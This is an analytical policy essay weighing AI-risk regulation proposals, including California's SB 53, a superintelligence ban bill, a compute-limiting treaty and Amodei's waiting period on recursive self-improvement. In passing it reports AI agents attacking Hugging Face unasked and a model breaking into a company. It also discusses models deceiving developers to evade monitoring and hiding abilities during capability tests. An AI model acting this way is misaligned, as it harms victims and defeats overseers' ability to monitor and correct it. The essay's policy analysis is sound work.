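Matthew Butterick, a lawyer and programmer, calls the habit of picturing AI disasters as science fiction the "Skynet fallacy", after the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026) argues that these scenarios express fear without pointing to realistic policies. He does not dismiss the danger, and predicted in 2024 that a catastrophe was much more likely to come from failed alignment than from a malicious machine. He thinks American laws such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act already cover much of what AI companies might do wrong, and that the real problem is that federal prosecutors won't enforce them. Butterick represents plaintiffs in eight copyright cases over AI, so critics of AI companies can have interests too.

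The argument about existing law is only partly convincing. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act mainly punishes people who break into computers intentionally. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the attack on Hugging Face, so a prosecutor might struggle to convict anyone under the act. A legislature would probably need to pass a new law to hold developers responsible for what their agents do unasked.

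SB 53 shows that legislators can do so without metaphors. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", if the result could be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that acts without meaningful human oversight and does something that would be murder or theft if a person did it. That wording compares a machine with a human criminal, which Sinha might dislike. But the legal duties and fines fall on the company, so in this case fear of systems escaping control did not excuse their developers.

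### A bill that both camps supported

The committee's analysis lists civil society groups, labour organisations and AI safety groups among the supporters of SB 53. Alongside its rules on catastrophic risk, the bill protects employees who report dangers and sets up a group to plan a public computing cluster, with three of the group's 14 seats reserved for representatives of affected workers' organisations. It could therefore appeal both to people who fear a takeover and to people who distrust corporate power. In 2023, Gebru and colleagues had already agreed with some of the pause letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to help people recognise synthetic media.

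People who fear a takeover still got more of what they wanted. The bill requires companies to publish how they assess catastrophic risk, but not to disclose the training data that Gebru and colleagues had asked to see. Its threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from a single incident also leaves out most of the harms on the 2023 list. A biased system that wrongly refused loans to thousands of people, one at a time, would not reach that threshold, so those people would need protection from a different law.

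## Bans, pauses and speed limits

Many people who fear an AI takeover want far more than the reports and fines in SB 53. Some would outlaw superintelligence, some would pause frontier development for a while, and Anthropic's chief executive would make labs wait before using a new model to help build the next one. These proposals depend heavily on disputed claims about alignment and the speed of takeoff, so a mistake about either could do serious harm.

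### The six-month pause of 2023

The open letter of March 2023 asked AI laboratories to use a six-month pause to agree on safety protocols that outside experts would audit. If the laboratories refused to pause, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium. No leading laboratory paused, either voluntarily or under government order.

The letter called for a pause that outsiders could verify, but verifying it would have been difficult. OpenAI had not disclosed how much computing power it used to train GPT-4, the model used as the limit, so nobody outside the company could have said exactly which training runs were too large.

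Dario Amodei now wants to slow AI down, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he writes that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody had a good use for the extra time. Models could not yet act coherently in the world, nor were they capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

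The incidents of 2026 support him on research. Anthropic learned about biased reasoning by investigating Mythos 5, and no model from 2023 could have broken into a company and reasoned its way to the false conclusion that the company was imaginary. But governments could have used the time even if researchers couldn't. Europe's standards bodies, for example, didn't need a dangerous model to start their slow work on the AI Act.

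Amodei's argument also implies that a slowdown would be useful only during a fairly short period, when models are capable enough to teach researchers something but too weak to do irreparable damage. He thinks that period has begun, but nobody knows how long it will last.

The pause proposed in 2023 would have delayed the benefits of AI by only six months if its supporters were wrong and takeoff lasted decades. Later proposals would restrict AI development much more.

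### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

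In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. They compare the prison terms to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The new department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

The summary defines superintelligence loosely enough to include any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That is closer to what most writers call AGI, and a prosecutor could argue that models already on sale meet the definition.

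The bill also bans systems with any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", defined as those that "could lead to" superintelligence. They include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, to get around restrictions and hack into computers, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify the system's own functions. Reason points out that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company. It objects that the bill would outlaw existing products, because the sponsors said in their own press release that today's models can hack into computers and automate research.

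The ban on deception would be even harder to comply with because it covers the capacity to deceive, and any model that can write a convincing liar in a novel has that capacity. Developers can try to train a model not to deceive its users, but they probably can't build a fluent model that is incapable of deception. Casar, who looks forward to medical breakthroughs, says the bill would not pause all AI. Congress would have to narrow the list a great deal for that to be true.

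Checking compliance would mean testing models for these traits, but no test can prove that a model lacks one. Reason notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so engineers would have good reason to worry about this.

The pause and the permanent ban depend on different premises. The pause depends on the speed premise, since in a takeoff lasting decades the department could write its rules while development continued. In that case the pause would have a serious drawback, because it has no fixed end and nobody knows how long a new department would take. The permanent ban would block superintelligence even after somebody had solved alignment, so if alignment proved easy, people would go without whatever a safe superintelligence could do for them until Congress repealed the law. Supporters might still want the ban because of the power a superintelligence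 would give its owner.

Several employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

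In November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, and he thought it might win some Republican votes. The original bill uses that term once without defining it. A narrower bill would need a definition, because laboratories already use AI in much of their research and Congress would have to decide how much of that use to allow.

### A treaty to limit training

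A national ban would leave foreign laboratories free to continue, and Casar said some people in the industry oppose a domestic pause for that reason. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) propose a treaty led by the United States and China. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

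The treaty would regulate training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Prohibited |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Less than 10<sup>22</sup> operations | Allowed without approval |

Many existing models took more computation to train than the upper limit would allow. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about four times as many operations as the limit. People could keep using such models but could not train new ones on that scale.

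Compliance can be checked because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Police and intelligence agencies would track down existing chips through supply records, electricity use and whistleblowers, and inspectors would have continuous access to the buildings that house them. Outside those buildings, nobody would be allowed to keep a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

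An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. At half that speed, a hidden cluster of 16 would reach the lower limit in about two weeks and the upper limit in about four years. Inspectors would therefore probably miss some unapproved runs of moderate size, but a secret run above the upper limit would take years or require many more chips.

Better algorithms would undermine these limits. If training efficiency keeps improving about threefold a year, then in a little over four years a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train today would take fewer than 10<sup>22</sup>, and anyone could train it without permission. The treaty would therefore also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no alternative.

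The research ban would be the hardest part to enforce, because a researcher can work on a new algorithm at home, which is easier to hide than a data centre. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and would use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to check what those people were doing.

Scher and colleagues base the treaty mainly on the harm and alignment premises. They also rely on the warning premise when they argue for stopping early because nobody can reliably predict when AI will become dangerous. Their argument doesn't require a fast takeoff, although the possibility of one makes them more cautious. If takeoff proved gradual, the treaty could hold back useful AI for decades to prevent a danger that people might have managed as it developed.

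Even if alignment proved easy, the treaty might last for years, because governments might want to see a strong field of alignment research with several years of success before lifting it. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that the treaty would give up America's lead in AI, hurt industry and financial markets, and create powers that a government could abuse. They consider the alternative worse, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it.

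The treaty may already be late by its own standards. Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that development should halt before anyone trained AI that could substantially automate AI research. After that, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would be more intrusive. METR's findings at Anthropic a year later suggest that this point is close and may have passed.

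### What governments have agreed to say

No group of governments has come close to adopting such a treaty. In late September 2026, several heads of state issued a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, said in the institute's response, *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), that it was the first time heads of state had recognised that companies could not manage the risks of AI alone. World leaders had also called for an international institution to govern AI, which Brakel considered an excellent first step.

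The statement doesn't depend on a fast takeoff, because AI can cause problems across borders however fast it develops. It would do little harm if the danger proved small, but a statement of this kind contains nothing inspectors can check.

Brakel wanted governments to go further and press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until researchers had made it safe. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, had made the same demand. Brakel also opposed any deal that shielded companies from liability, and asked governments to invest in hardware that could verify a future agreement between the United States and China. That investment would be worthwhile even for a government undecided about a treaty, because it could not agree to one later without a way to check compliance.

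### Amodei's plan

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the attack on Hugging Face had shown him how a swarm of misaligned agents could behave. He worried that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His argument therefore relied on the speed and alignment premises, but it didn't depend on predicting human extinction.

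He proposed three steps, which need not happen in order:

1. Every frontier company gives independent evaluators roughly the same access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and its training methods. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support.
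3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the problem of verifying that everyone complies.

The evaluators would make the other steps easier to check, because outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept a promise to slow down if only the company knows how fast it is going.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines five principles for a law. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model when they started training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and the government could block a dangerous one even if the company used it only internally. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. The other two principles are a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and pacing of the frontier as a whole.

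The speed limit is the most original part. Amodei points out that recursive self-improvement ranges from a model writing routine code for filtering data, as models have done for years, to a model building its successor without any human involvement or understanding. He would make companies wait rather than try to define exactly where the danger begins. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after a company develops a significantly more capable model, nobody could use it to improve future frontier models. An agency could extend the wait substantially.

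This avoids some of the problems with the Sanders and Casar bill, because it restricts how people use a model for a set time rather than banning the model for what it might be able to do. But somebody would still have to decide when a model was "significantly" more capable, and a company could try to avoid the wait by making many small upgrades. Evaluators could check records of how the company used its models, but some cases would be borderline. A fix that makes training more stable, for example, could help both safety research and capabilities.

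### How much time a waiting period buys

During the wait, the laboratory can keep doing research with its old model, so it loses less time than it spends waiting. Suppose a new model would double the pace of research. In 90 days with the old model, the laboratory would do what it could have done in 45 days with the new one, so it would lose 45 days. If the new model would speed up research by only 5 per cent, the laboratory would lose about four days.

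A waiting period therefore holds back little progress if AI only slightly accelerates research, and more if a fast takeoff is under way. Legislators would not have to predict which will happen. If alignment proved easy, the laboratory would have lost a few weeks or months for little benefit, but much less than it would lose under a permanent ban.

Anthropic adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days, "as an experiment". According to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), it also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first major stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January.

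*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project's reply, estimates how much these measures would delay more powerful AI. A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, however small, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait throughout the takeoff would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. The delay to pretraining would gain only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue.

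Lifland calls these figures highly uncertain, and the group's earlier forecasts badly underestimated how soon AI progress would speed up, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. But the figures are consistent with the simpler calculation that a wait gains less time than it lasts.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström made a similar point much more angrily in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposed that Anthropic would build six more generations of Claude before losing control of one. Six waits of 14 days would then give humanity 84 extra days. Häggström acknowledged that even this estimate is generous, because it assumes that no progress happens during the waits.

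Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing down to 50. After reading the November essay, he changed the 50 to 85 and repeated that the driver should stop. Amodei agrees that there may be a cliff nearby, which others dispute, so he has to explain why a 14-day waiting period is enough. He calls it a first small step. Lifland sees some value in it as practice, since a company that had never tried a waiting period would probably be slow to adopt a longer one.

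### Should one company slow down alone?

Häggström objects even more strongly to Amodei's unwillingness to adopt the longer wait until competitors do. He thinks a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do. People with very different politics have made a similar demand, for example in Reason's *AI executives want international regulation. They could just slow down themselves* (2026).

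Amodei answers that Anthropic has more influence over the industry while it is in front, because other companies copy the leader's safety practices. He admits that leading also makes AI advance faster. The Future of Life Institute rejects this strategy. In November, its chair, Max Tegmark, accused Anthropic of wearing "two faces" by warning the public about recursive self-improvement while boasting about it to investors. The institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) adds that Anthropic had abandoned an earlier promise to pause unsafe development. A company that has dropped one voluntary limit could also drop a 14-day wait, so the critics and Amodei have the same reason to want a law.

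If Anthropic stopped alone, its rivals would probably slow down only partly, as Gan's model suggests, and its influence might fade. Stopping might also persuade governments that the danger was real. Giving up billions of dollars in revenue would be more convincing than publishing another essay, though nobody can measure that effect in advance.

### A pause and a deal with China

Lifland supports Amodei's first three principles and would also let the government block dangerous models, despite "many huge problems" with giving it that power. But the AI Futures Project wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. The MIRI treaty is one deal it says it would accept. Under its plan, if China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

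Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes companies can build it safely. He would work with China on safety but keep the export controls that limit its access to advanced chips.

The main disagreement is over how long alignment will take. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland expects that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, even if AI helps with the research. If Amodei is right, the United States could slow down enough without China's agreement, and a long pause would delay medicines unnecessarily. If Lifland is right, an extra year or two would be too short to learn how to align a superintelligence.

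The two also differ on how to enforce a slower pace. Amodei would block models that reach certain capability levels unless their safety and security had improved to match. The AI Futures Project would rather limit how much computing power companies may use for AI research. Inspectors could check such a limit more easily, but it would slow down useful research that posed no danger.

An immediate American pause would be a gamble on China's response. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States would have only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and arms control talks often take longer. Lifland's plan limits the potential loss by letting development resume if the talks fail, though pressure on American negotiators would grow each month.

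### Objections to any slowdown

Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Some critics want him to go much further, but others reject slowing down. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He also said that whoever wins superintelligence wins, an argument that works only if alignment is fairly easy.

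Adam Thierer and Nicholas Thielman of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, object to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act mainly because they expect it to damage the economy and expand government power. Their paper, *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), cites a projection that companies will invest $10.3 trillion in AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032. They also see a contradiction in Sanders's plans. He has proposed that the public own half of the frontier AI companies and share in their profits, but those profits would shrink if he restricted what the companies could build.

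The $10.3 trillion is projected investment, not an estimate of what a pause would cost. Data centres could still run existing models during a pause if the law allowed it. But investors are also paying for future models, so they might cut spending as soon as Congress announced an indefinite pause.

A short waiting period would probably do much less economic harm. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day it announced its 14-day wait. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have agreed with Häggström that 14 days was trivial.

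## Rules meant to work whichever side is right

Some proposals would require far less of AI companies than a ban, a pause or even a short waiting period. Dean Ball thinks it is too early for most AI regulation, but he told Wiblin in an 80,000 Hours interview that transparency requirements and whistleblower protections would help in almost any future. Supporters recommend such measures whether alignment is hard or easy and whether takeoff is fast or gradual, because the measures impose little burden if they prove unnecessary. But a measure can be worth adopting in all four cases and still be far too weak in one of them.

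### What SB 53 makes companies disclose

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the oversight of frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of the first, California's SB 53, which covers models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train. The largest developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they identify dangerous capabilities, what they do about them and how they protect their models from theft. Each company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards.

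The framework must also cover risks from models that a company uses only internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The company sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its risk assessments for these models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. This duty matters most in a fast takeoff, because the most dangerous system might never go on sale. But a capability that doubles every 3.6 months grows about 1.8-fold between quarterly summaries.

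Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident require that somebody has been hurt or that a catastrophic risk has already caused harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Legislators narrowed some of these categories late in the process to incidents that cause harm, according to the California Assembly analysis.

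As a result, the law did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called this a mistake. Airlines report near misses because the next one might be a crash, and a law meant to give early warning of AI disasters needs the same kind of report. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, has since asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

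The public will learn little from the reports that companies do file. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state will publish only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027. Johnson (2025), a reporter at CalMatters, points out that readers won't know which models were involved.

The whistleblower rules have a similar gap. They protect only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents, and late amendments removed contractors. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, describes the safeguards as weaker than critics had sought. Other employees can still rely on California's general protection for people who report lawbreaking, but a company can create a serious danger without breaking the law. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, give the example of Anthropic's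 Mythos model, since releasing a model that capable without warning would probably have been legal. They support a federal bill from Senator Chuck Grassley that would protect people who report substantial and specific dangers even when nobody has broken a law.

Even perfect disclosure would not stop a dangerous model, because SB 53 gives no official the power to block one. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company subject to all of the law's duties.

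### Who checks the disclosures

Ball supported SB 53, and in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* he defends its lack of detailed safety standards. He doubts that officials could write good standards yet and thinks bad ones could easily make companies less safe. His main complaint is that nobody checks whether companies follow their own frameworks. He compares this to a country where Walmart had to publish its income but there were no auditors, so investors would have no reason to trust the figure.

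The problem appeared soon after the law took effect. Within a day of OpenAI releasing GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, a campaign group called The Midas Project alleged on X that OpenAI had broken SB 53. OpenAI's framework was ambiguous, as such documents tend to be, and no trusted institution could settle what it meant, so people argued about it online.

Ball proposes that private bodies, supervised by federal agencies, verify AI companies' safety claims and report the results, partly in public. This wouldn't strictly require a new law, because insurers could refuse to cover a company that failed verification. (Ball discloses a small stake in an AI insurance start-up.) But insurers care about claims they might have to pay, so pressure from them is better suited to preventing a costly break-in than a catastrophe that would bankrupt the insurer too.

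He lists several ways such bodies could fail. Their fees could keep new companies out of the market, the industry could capture them, or verification could become box-ticking. Audits could also be too slow. In Ball's more cautious scenario for automated research, noticeably better models arrive every one or two months, so six to twelve would arrive between yearly audits. An early version of SB 53 would have required yearly audits, but only from 2030, according to the bill digests on CalMatters' Digital Democracy site. That is three years after the AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human researchers.

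### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators who work inside a company could notice a problem the same week it arises. Amodei wants them to have roughly the same access as employees. In December 2026, California lawmakers proposed stationing independent auditors inside frontier companies, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026).

Bank supervision is the usual model. Ball prefers it to drug approval because a drug stays the same once approved, while AI products change constantly. A bank supervisor examines how the whole business manages risk and sends it a list of "matters requiring attention". In Ball's version, private bodies chartered and audited by the government would do this work.

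So far, outside evaluators have worked under terms that companies agreed to. Those terms limited what METR could publish about Anthropic and what the investigators of the Hugging Face attack could examine at OpenAI. A law could instead set minimum terms, including access to unreleased models, training methods and staff, and the right to choose which questions to investigate.

Whether to publish evaluators' reports is harder to settle, because a full report could help rival developers or hackers. SB 53 has a sensible rule for documents that companies publish themselves. They may remove trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. If the same rule applied to evaluators' reports, and an agency could read the originals, companies would find it harder to hide an embarrassing result by claiming it must stay secret.

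Banking also shows how supervision can fail. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, Federal Reserve supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it. They had seen many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them in time. An evaluator who discovers a dangerous model needs to be able to report it to someone with the power to stop it, and in a fast takeoff that person would have to act within days.

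If alignment is easy and takeoff is fast, the main dangers are theft and the power of whoever controls the system. Giving evaluators the same access as employees then raises the risk of theft, because it adds people whom a spy could bribe or deceive.

### Rules with a trigger

A conditional rule has no effect until a model shows a stated capability. Holden Karnofsky, who has worked on AI risk for many years, calls such promises "if-then commitments". For example, if a model can guide an amateur through making a chemical weapon, then its developer must have strong safeguards against misuse before releasing it. People who disagree about when a model will be able to do this can accept the same rule, because those who expect it next year get a limit before it happens and those who expect it to take decades lose very little by agreeing.

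SB 53 makes some of these commitments legally binding, because companies must define thresholds in their frameworks and do what they promised. But a company can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Europe's code of practice for general-purpose models is more demanding. Signatories set their own tiers of risk and promise not to proceed with a model whose risks they find unacceptable. They also write a report on how each model complies. Winter and Bullock note that some of these documents go to a regulator, the European AI Office, and contain far more detail than the American state laws require.

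The trigger is the hardest part to write. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to models that cost over $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues more generally that heavy rules based on early technical assumptions work badly once the technology changes. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update the definitions. Ball would rather select companies by their research spending, which they already track for tax purposes and have no reason to understate.

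These measures only determine which companies and models a law covers. A trigger based on capability must also fire early enough for safeguards to be in place before a model becomes dangerous. If tests take place every three months and imposing the safeguards takes another two, a model could improve for five months after passing the threshold. The table shows how far below the dangerous level the trigger would have to be in that case, and how far below if a government starts writing a law only when it sees the test result and needs 24 months.

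| Capability doubles every | Trigger if the law already exists | Trigger if the law takes 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 75 per cent of the dangerous level | 25 per cent |
| 3.6 months | 38 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 1 month | 3 per cent | Practically zero |

The first two rows strongly support passing conditional rules in advance. At the current pace of METR's time horizons, a government with such a rule could wait until a model was more than a third of the way to danger, when the evidence would be far clearer than at 1 per cent. The last row shows that the approach breaks down in a fast takeoff, because a trigger at 3 per cent would apply to many harmless models and companies would press for a higher one.

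Unreliable tests make this worse. If a test could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, as with METR's time-horizon estimates, the 38 per cent trigger would have to fall to about 17 per cent. A model that recognised the test and hid its ability might never set off the trigger. Some capabilities also appear only when users add new tools to a model that has already passed the test.

Someone must then enforce the rule quickly. The default also matters, because a slow agency delays the company if a model that reaches the threshold must stay switched off until the agency clears it, but exposes the public to the model's risks if the company may run it until the agency objects. SB 53 leaves enforcement to a lawsuit after the violation, which would come too late to stop a danger that grew within weeks.

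### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient to harm than restrict models, because they expect AI to spread slowly enough for defences to keep up. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they propose early-warning systems, accident reporting, legal protection for outside researchers who test AI systems, and incentives for software developers and other defenders to use AI. They also want more technical expertise in government and protection for institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press. Several of their measures overlap with SB 53.

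Defence against biological weapons shows how resilience could work. Ball describes four layers of protection: AI companies watch for suspicious use, firms that make DNA screen their customers and orders, health agencies monitor for new germs, and manufacturers stand ready to produce vaccines. Each layer will miss some attempts. If firms screened only orders of at least 50 units of DNA, a criminal could place many orders of 49 and join the pieces together. But one layer can stop some of what another misses. If four independent layers each stopped 80 per cent of attempts, only about one attempt in 600 would succeed.

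That figure depends on the layers failing independently. A highly capable system could look for a plan that gets through all four, and its chance of success would then be much higher. The layers also take years to build, so in a takeoff that lasts months, only defences already in place would help.

The research organisation RAND argues that resilience becomes more important as AI risks become more severe and spread more easily between systems. This is true up to a point, but humanity can't recover from extinction, so resilience can help against that risk only by stopping an attack before it succeeds. Another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), recommends preparing to avoid strategic disaster without restricting the pace of AI. That strategy has no way to slow the danger if it grows faster than the preparations.

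One of Narayanan and Kapoor's measures, support for openly available models, would not suit both sides. They acknowledge that releasing models openly could unleash a superintelligence, so the measure makes sense only for someone who already thinks that danger is small.

### Keeping options open

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate well later. They call this "radical optionality". Besides disclosure and whistleblower protection, they want the government to test models, hire experts, set security standards for AI companies and share information with allies. Most of these measures cost taxpayers money but hardly burden companies. For example, the Biden administration proposed a reporting rule that would have required about five companies to email the government every few months.

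The strategy is radical in how much its proponents would spend. They argue that even if a measure had a 95 per cent chance of being wasted, a 5 per cent chance of improving the most important invention in history would justify its cost a thousand times over. That reasoning would support almost any programme with a small chance of helping, so it doesn't help a government choose between them. Their comparison with Britain is more useful. The British AI Security Institute gets roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart, though most frontier companies are American.

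They also oppose stopping states from regulating AI before Congress decides what to do instead. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so a mistake could last for years. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). It would also create a federal framework, which addresses part of their objection. But a capability that kept doubling every 3.6 months would grow a thousandfold in those three years. If the framework proved inadequate, states could not make up for it with their own laws on model development.

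Bullock (2026) concedes that officials with new powers might use them too eagerly. He and Winter also worry that a government could use such powers to entrench itself or punish its opponents, and they point to the American defence department's use of wartime authorities against Anthropic in a contract dispute. They therefore leave out broader emergency powers, although they accept that the classic catastrophes would require fast executive action. They also suggest that governments use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders, which would help most if alignment were easy and an aligned system could otherwise give its owner overwhelming power.

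Leaving out emergency powers may be wise, but it is a serious weakness if alignment is hard and takeoff is fast. The government would have good information and excellent staff but no legal means to halt a project at short notice. As a reader of Bullock's article commented, the harder problem is deciding when to use such powers.

RAND's "Freedom of Action" strategy is broader. As Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark summarises it in *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026), the United States would invest in AI safety, develop technology to verify international agreements, modernise its security agencies and write "break-glass" plans for emergencies. These steps are meant to let it choose later among very different strategies, including dominating AI development, joining a verified global moratorium and even destroying foreign AI projects. The choice would depend on facts nobody knows yet, such as how close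 the danger is and whether countries can cooperate to restrain development.

But a government can't keep all these options open at once. If it visibly prepared to destroy a rival's data centres, the rival would have less reason to sign a moratorium. Waiting can also rule out some options. Miotti argues that a ban gets harder to monitor as chips and algorithms improve. If so, every year spent learning whether a ban is necessary makes it less likely to work. RAND's verification research would help if it advanced faster than the technology it was meant to monitor.

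### The measures in the four cases

| Measure | Hard alignment, fast takeoff | Hard alignment, gradual takeoff | Easy alignment, fast takeoff | Easy alignment, gradual takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and whistleblowers | May reveal the danger to officials who can't stop it | Shows which failures keep coming back | Shows who is far ahead | Exposes careless companies |
| Evaluators inside companies | Quickest warning, if someone can order a halt | Can check whether fixes work | Can see how a company uses its power, but add a security risk | Mostly an expense |
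| Conditional rules | Need a very low trigger and an automatic halt | Work best here | Limit misuse by customers more than by owners | May never take effect |
| Resilience | Only existing defences help | Limits damage while research continues | Helps against thieves and criminals | Most useful here |
| Keeping options open | Options may expire unused | Gives time to choose well | Helps only if the government restrains itself too | Leaves some unused capacity |

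All five measures work better in a gradual takeoff, because each depends on people having time to read a report, repair a system or reach a decision. They are therefore less neutral between the two sides than their supporters suggest. Someone who thinks a fast takeoff is unlikely can regard them as nearly a complete policy, but those who expect one may see them as preparation for a more important policy.

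### What the agreement leaves out

Winter and Bullock think a treaty against frontier AI would be bad policy and has no realistic chance of becoming law soon. They still invite its supporters to back their measures in the meantime, since stronger institutions would be better than the present ones on almost any view. Many supporters of a ban could accept that, because inspectors, whistleblowers and secure laboratories would all make a ban easier to enforce.

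They object to treating this agreement as if it settled the dispute. MIRI thinks "wait and see" is probably not survivable, and on that view, collecting better information before deciding is still waiting. Everyone can support a reporting law without saying which report would make them stop development. Politicians can then claim to have acted on AI, as they can with the White House Accord, while companies continue at the same speed.

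Some advocates of delay propose next steps that show how far apart the two sides are. AI Futures' *AI 2040* proposes to delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. It also accepts a standoff in which countries could destroy one another's computing power. Supporting SB 53 does not commit anyone to any of these steps.

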